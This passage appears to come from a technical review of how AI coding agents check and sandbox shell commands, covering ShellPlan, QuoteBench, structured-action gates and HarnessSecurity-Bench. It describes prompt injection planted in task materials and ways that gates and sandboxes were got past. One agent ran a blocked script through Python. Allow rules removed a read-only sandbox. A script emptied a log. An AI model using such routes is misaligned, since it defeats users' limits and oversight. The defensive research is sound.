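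The lower row needs an actual run as well as a syntax check. `bash -n` rejects the fifth case in the list of test commands, but `bash -c` executes the first line before it reaches the faulty second one, so a forbidden command on the first line would take effect despite the syntax error. The tester should also make the checker itself fail, by stopping the parser process, exceeding its time limit or supplying a node type it doesn't handle, and confirm that the gate asks each time.

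The tests have to use the same **shell versions** that the agent will start on users' machines. Bash 5.3 added a form of command substitution that runs in the current shell, so it can change variables and the directory for later commands. Bash 5.3 runs `date` when given `echo ${ date; }`, while Bash 5.2 reports a bad substitution. The GNU Bash manual (2026) changed again in January, adding the semicolon to the characters that can follow the opening brace. A test that runs only Bash 5.2, as ParseGap does, would mark commands that use this form as inactive and could miss a checker that approves them. The tester should run the whole set in every supported shell with the agent's startup options.

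**Regression cases** are stored tests for faults that developers have already fixed. Public advisories are a good source. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), for example, describes a fixed flaw in Claude Code's read-only check that involved short options and `IFS`, the variable that determines where Bash splits the results of expansions. A developer of another checker can write tests for both features, with a harmless program in place of the attack. Each case should have a few variants, because a fix may match only the exact text in the original report.

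GitHub keeps its stored tests in files named by version and requires a new check whenever the specification or the parser's behaviour changes. A gate based on tree-sitter should also rerun its tests after an update to the grammar, the shell or any program it has a specification for.

If 300 independent test commands produce no over-allow, the true rate for similar commands could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who will look for commands that the tests left out. Random mutation can find some of these before an attacker does. When it produces an over-allow, the developer can shorten the command until only the cause remains, then add the result to the regression cases.

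## Running exactly what was checked, inside a sandbox

Differential testing lets developers fix only the disagreements between a checker and a shell that their tests expose. These fixes don't remove the cause, which is that the shell parses the original text again with its own parser.

An agent can run the structure that the checker approved, so that the shell doesn't parse the command again, when it could read it differently. It can also have the operating system limit what every command can do, which reduces the harm when an approval is wrong.

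### Text that changes before the shell reads it

Software between the model and the shell can alter a command. An agent may wrap the command in `ssh host "..."` to run it on a remote machine, or in a similar line with `sh -c "..."` to run it in a container. If the agent inserts the command without escaping it, one shell parses the text and a second shell parses the result.

The command `echo 'costs $5'` prints `costs $5`, but pasting it into `bash -c "..."` makes it print only `costs`. The outer shell treats the single quotes as ordinary characters inside the double quotes, so it expands `$5` as a variable, which is empty here.

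In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from such a wrapper. (This is not the Li who wrote *ParseGap*.) For each of 56 tasks, a model writes one Bash command, such as one that writes an exact text to a file, and a program checks the resulting files. They ran every reply twice, once directly and once inside an unescaped `bash -c "..."`, so any difference must come from the added shell.

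Across eight models, 415 of 448 replies worked when run directly, but only 123 of those also worked inside the wrapper. Each model's success rate fell by between 55.4 and 73.2 percentage points. Even on tasks without awkward characters, the rate fell by at least 28.6 points. A real SSH connection gave almost the same results. When Li and colleagues escaped the replies correctly before inserting them, all 448 had the same outcome as in the direct run.

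Six of the eight models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points when told about the wrapper. But the commands they wrote for the wrapper did much worse without it, so whether a command is correct depends on how it reaches the shell.

The QuoteBench results show why a gate should check the final string, after the agent has added any wrapper. A gate that checks the model's text before then approves text that no shell will read in that form. The agent should pass the checked string to the shell as a single argument, without building a new command around it. An error at this point is easy to miss afterwards, because between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed commands in QuoteBench reported success. QuoteBench measures reliability, and its wrapper omits the escaping on purpose, so its figures don't show how many agents omit it by mistake.

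### Compiling the text into a plan

ShellPlan, the checker that Li built alongside ParseGap, doesn't use a shell at all. Li describes a process with these steps:

1. ShellPlan parses the text once and compiles it into a plan, a tree of commands joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` or `|`. It accepts variables, wildcards, redirections and command substitutions, but every program name must be fixed text. It escalates anything outside this subset, with a code that gives the reason.
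2. It checks every command in the plan, including those inside substitutions. The policy has to permit the program, and the options, operands, assignments and redirections have to fit the specifications.
3. When it reaches a command, it expands the variables and wildcards itself.
4. It checks the resulting argument vector against the same specification and confirms that the program file lies outside the project.
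5. It starts the program with `execve`, the Linux system call that takes a program file and a list of arguments.

The second check is necessary because some facts can't be known until the command is about to run. For example, if the pattern in `uniq *.txt` matches two files, ShellPlan counts two operands at this point and stops.

A line can therefore stop halfway. If ShellPlan rejects the plan during the first two steps, nothing in the line runs, but if it rejects an expanded command later, earlier commands may already have finished. The agent then has to tell the model which commands ran, or the model may repeat them.

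ShellPlan also opens the files for redirections itself. If the policy allows writing in the project, ShellPlan walks down the path one folder at a time, refuses to follow symbolic links, and checks that the file has no other hard links before emptying it. This leaves an attacker little opportunity to swap a folder between the check and the write. In a stress test, another process repeatedly swapped a folder for a link to a location outside the project. None of the 1,000 rounds wrote outside the project, but 741 ended in an unhandled error, which a user would see as a crash.

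ShellPlan checks a repository's settings before it starts Git. It also restricts `sed`, which edits text according to a short script, by using `sed`'s own sandbox option to reject scripts that run programs or access other files.

### Two theorems and what they assume

Li proves two statements about a mathematical model of ShellPlan. The first is about which processes ShellPlan starts. ShellPlan never passes any part of the text to a shell. If the text doesn't compile or the plan fails the policy, ShellPlan starts none of the commands and opens none of the redirection targets. If the plan passes, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a command from the plan that has passed the final check or one of a few fixed probes, such as the one that reads Git's settings.

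This theorem doesn't promise that Bash would have done the same thing. Li found a case where the results differ:

```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world`, but ShellPlan prints `test=` because it gives the `cat` inside the substitution an empty input. Nothing forbidden happens, but the model gets the wrong output. Removing the shell replaces a possible security error with a possible error in the result, which is usually preferable.

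The second theorem applies to plans in which ShellPlan has a specification for every program. Such a plan writes only to permitted redirection targets, apart from temporary files created by `sort` and an index that Git refreshes. It starts only its own commands, the probes, and helpers named in trusted settings.

It depends on two assumptions:

- The environment variables, the settings outside the project and the programs outside the project are trustworthy. An attacker controls only files inside the project and text that the agent reads.
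- Each program behaves as its specification describes when it receives permitted arguments.

The second assumption matters most because it contains all the knowledge about programs that a shell grammar lacks. Li tested parts of it. For 1,213 options, ShellPlan and the real program agreed on whether the next word was the option's value, after an earlier round had exposed nine disagreements. Li also tried all 85 permitted Git settings with nine subcommands and did not see any unexpected programs start. These results apply to the installed versions, such as Git 2.43.0, and a new release could change them.

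*ParseGap* contains only sketches of the proofs. Li plans to release the full proofs with the code after the disclosure period, so outsiders can't yet check the proofs or whether the code matches the model. Proving a theorem about the model didn't prevent security faults in the program. Li's own reviews found eight in the first version and six in the second. The third review found one more, which remains in the tested version and involves specially prepared Git folders when the policy allows writing.

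### What ShellPlan stopped and what it cost

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 active attack commands from the ParseGap suites. In a separate benchmark, ten models worked on attack tasks and harmless tasks behind different gates:

| Gate | Attack runs that reached their target, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62 | 93 |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 |
| a language model as judge | 6 | 87 |
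| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 |

Zero in 90 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4% on similar tasks. ShellPlan mainly hindered the weaker models. The six strongest completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks with it, while the four smaller ones completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 of 40 without a gate. No one was available to approve commands, so every escalation counted as a refusal. In 40 of the 100 tasks, Li also deliberately asked for syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support. ShellPlan rejected the first command in all 40, but the models still completed 25 by rewriting the command or using another tool.

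Direct execution alone doesn't explain this result. The early prototype without specifications for individual programs still admitted 32 of the 55 harmful utility uses. In those cases, it ran exactly the command it had checked, and that command wrote a file or started a program that the policy forbade.

Li also replayed recorded sessions from real agents. On the sessions from SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, and the output matched Bash byte for byte every time. On sessions from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, it admitted 0 of 108. OpenHands had put `cd` and the project's path in front of every command, and ShellPlan doesn't support `cd` because it doesn't track the current directory. Li proposes adding this. Until then, ShellPlan can't admit commands that OpenHands writes this way, even though most of the commands after the `cd` may be acceptable.

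Li designed ShellPlan, assembled the attacks and ran the evaluation. Li fixed the test protocol for the recorded sessions in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. The attack results are more exposed to blind spots, because Li could have overlooked the same thing in both the defense and the attacks.

A simpler agent could adopt part of the idea by starting the program directly, without a shell, when a line contains a single external program. Codex's function for plain commands already produces the list of words the agent would need to do this. Supporting pipes, directory changes and Bash's built-in commands would take more work and amount to writing a small shell.

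### Replacing shell text with structured actions

An agent can also avoid command text altogether. Instead of writing `rm docs/old.txt`, the model fills in fields:

```
{"operation": "delete", "path": "/work/docs/old.txt"}
```

These fields contain no shell quotes or operators that a checker could misread. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studied a gate that checks actions in this form. For each action, the gate receives the operation, the files involved and the file system zone that each path resolves to. If the action names a program by its path, the gate also receives a hash of the program's contents, so it can recognize a renamed copy.

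An approval produces a single-use credential for the approved operation with its exact files and arguments, so a changed or repeated request fails. A stored allow rule is less strict because it may match many later commands.

Jing's gate also accepts ordinary commands, but a separate parser, the "realiser", first has to turn them into actions, and it has the usual weaknesses of a parser. It marks pipelines, subshells and command substitutions as undecidable. In an earlier version, text that failed to parse produced an empty argument list, so the gate had nothing to deny. Two components that supplied actions also used one field differently, and the gate gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on which component had sent it.

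Jing ran 65 test scripts, 57 designed to be harmful and eight harmless. Without the gate, 25 of the harmful scripts had a forbidden effect. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts ran. In this experiment the realiser had to parse the scripts first, so the result covers the parser as well as the gate. When Jing also blocked every script that received an "ask", all eight harmless ones failed. The gate had returned "ask" because of comment lines and surrounding template code, not because of anything the scripts did.

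The gate's checks depend on the fields it receives. It can establish that two paths lead to the same file, but it has no model of a network request. It checks each statement separately, so a change to `PATH` in one doesn't affect how it checks a program name in the next. It also can't determine the model's reason for an action. One person wrote the rules, the test cases and the deliberate faults that Jing used to test them. The tests caught 46 of 50 faults, and three of the four they missed revealed cases that the tests didn't cover.

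Structured actions don't prevent a model's own mistakes either. In a small trial by Li and colleagues, 11 of 36 structured programs failed, most often because the model had copied markers from the task description into a file. A coding agent also needs to run compilers, test runners and many other programs. Once the list of operations includes "run this program with these arguments", the gate again has to check what each argument does.

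### What the operating system enforces

The operating system applies a sandbox's limits when a process tries to open a file or a network connection, whether the process is `rm`, a test or a program hidden in encoded text.

Claude Code's sandbox uses Apple's Seatbelt framework on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can by default write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. A connection to a new network domain needs approval. The same limits apply to every process a command starts, which matters for commands such as `npm test` that run code defined in project files.

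Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send private keys to another machine. If the sandbox limited only network access, the agent could change the system to escape those limits.

Some defaults weaken this protection. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it isn't available on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. This fail-open default is awkward alongside a gate that fails closed, because users may rely on limits that aren't there.

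The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file tools run outside it, as do hooks, which are commands users configure to run automatically. Anthropic therefore says the Bash sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs, and describes placing it inside a container or virtual machine. That outer layer can also confine programs the agent itself starts, such as a Git status check that runs before the model has proposed a command.

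### Is parsing still worth the trouble?

One view is that only confinement by the operating system counts as a security boundary, because an attacker needs a checker to make just one error about the syntax, the program, its arguments or its paths. All eight production checkers in Li's study approved harmful uses of ordinary utilities. In the same cases, Codex's read-only sandbox by itself prevented every lasting change that Li monitored. On this view, allow rules and prompts are a convenience for the user, and developers' time is better spent on the sandbox.

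The evidence is stronger for the sandbox as a defense against an attacker. ShellPlan also admitted none of the 55 utility cases, but Li built both ShellPlan and the test.

But a sandbox still allows harmful actions within the access it grants. Jing reran the 65 scripts without the gate, with the same policy written as a profile for AppArmor, a Linux security module. Eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred. A profile that grants write access to a folder can't stop a command from destroying what is in it. Codex's workspace-write sandbox had the same limit in Li's tests. It protected all eight targets among Git's own files and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as its designers intended. Deleting a build folder requires the same permission as deleting the source code, and a normal push connects to the same server as one that overwrites a colleague's work.

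A gate can tell these apart because it has the program's name and arguments. It can also reduce prompts by recognizing commands that don't need approval and prompting only for actions that the sandbox would allow but the user might regret.

Claude Code's sandbox mode relies on the operating system for most of its protection and uses rules about the command text for particular actions. In auto-allow mode, it runs sandboxed commands without asking, but deny rules still apply. An `rm` command aimed at a critical path still goes through the normal permission process, and an ask rule for `git push` still causes a prompt. Some commands that begin with a variable assignment or use `eval` also cause a prompt, unless a rule or the permission mode allows them.

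An attacker may still get a command past those rules, so the sandbox should give access only to things the user can do without or restore, such as a project with a recent copy elsewhere.

### What each mechanism changed in practice

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these protections in six agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They planted malicious instructions in the materials for 23 coding tasks, then ran the agents with and without a given protection. All the agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, and each combination ran ten times. Separate programs checked whether the attack had worked and whether the agent had done the legitimate work.

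| Mechanism | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Legitimate checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| path restriction | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

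Each mechanism had its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms. In the first row, "off" means a second language model reviewed permission requests, so the figures don't describe human reviewers.

Network isolation can block the user's work along with an attack. In one task, the agent had to install a package from a registry, and the installation also triggered a malicious connection. With isolation on, Claude Code's attack rate on this task fell from 100% to zero, but the share of legitimate checks it passed also fell, from 96% to 76%. A rule that allowed connections only to the registry might have preserved more of the work.

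The average for path restriction combines two very different results. In Codex, where the setting was its workspace-write sandbox, attack success fell from 100% to zero. In Claude Code it stayed at 97.5%. Mechanisms with the same name can protect different things in different products, so a user has to test the setting on the actual agent.

The effect of allowlists also varied between agents. Attack success fell to 18.3% in Qwen Code but only to 95.0% in gptme, an open-source terminal agent. In one Qwen Code run, the gate blocked an unauthorized script, but the agent then ran it through Python, which the list allowed. A positive specification avoids this interpreter problem by requiring approval for `python3` with a script.

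The denylist did better than Chen and Lin's findings would suggest. Zhu and colleagues had fixed the planted instructions in advance, so no attacker was looking for a command missing from the list. The result supports using a denylist against known harmful acts, but it is little evidence of how well one would work against an adaptive attacker.

### Keeping approval separate from the sandbox

According to OpenAI, the sandbox sets the technical limits, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask before crossing them.

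In Claude Code, a command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves this second attempt. Someone who adds a rule for `curl` to avoid repeated permission prompts may not realize that the rule can also let `curl` run without the sandbox's limits on files and network access.

If a checker approves a harmful command by mistake, the sandbox should limit the damage. If the approval also turns off the sandbox, one mistake removes both protections. Li found that allow rules in Codex CLI could remove a read-only sandbox that the user had selected. ShellPlan never changes the sandbox settings, whatever its verdict.

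Li's test of ShellPlan inside Codex shows another way developers can lose the sandbox's protection. ShellPlan ran as an external tool, outside Codex's sandbox but under a user account with few rights. It stopped all five attacks in the test, but any command it wrongly approved would have run with less protection than a sandboxed one.

Some tools do need access that the sandbox denies. A safer procedure treats that access as a separate request:

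```
handle(command):
    verdict = gate(command)
    if verdict == DENY:
        return REFUSED
    if verdict == ASK and the user declines:
        return REFUSED

    result = run(command, sandbox = configured_limits)

    if the sandbox blocked a path or host:
        ask the user about that path or host
        if the user agrees:
            result = run(command, sandbox = configured_limits + that access)

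    return result
```

The second run keeps every limit except the one the user relaxed. It can repeat effects from the first run, for example by adding the same line to a file again, so the agent should show what has already happened before retrying.

Vendors support parts of this procedure. Anthropic recommends giving a tool access to one more directory rather than excluding it from the sandbox, and OpenAI lets users add writable directories without removing the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Users who want to keep these retries can add an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which takes precedence over a matching allow rule.

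Claude Code also has a list of commands that always run outside the sandbox. A line runs outside only if every command in it matches the list and it contains no directory change, command substitution or redirection to a file. This handles unclear text well, because when the checker can't interpret a command with confidence, it can leave it in the sandbox without having to ask the user.

Even a narrow exception to the sandbox can allow more than it appears to. `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file in the project, so an agent that can edit that file can decide what the command does outside the sandbox. The gate's own files are also at risk if an agent can edit them. In Jing's runs without the gate, one script emptied the experiment's log, destroying 47 earlier entries. An agent's permission rules, sandbox settings and logs should therefore be stored where its commands can't write.
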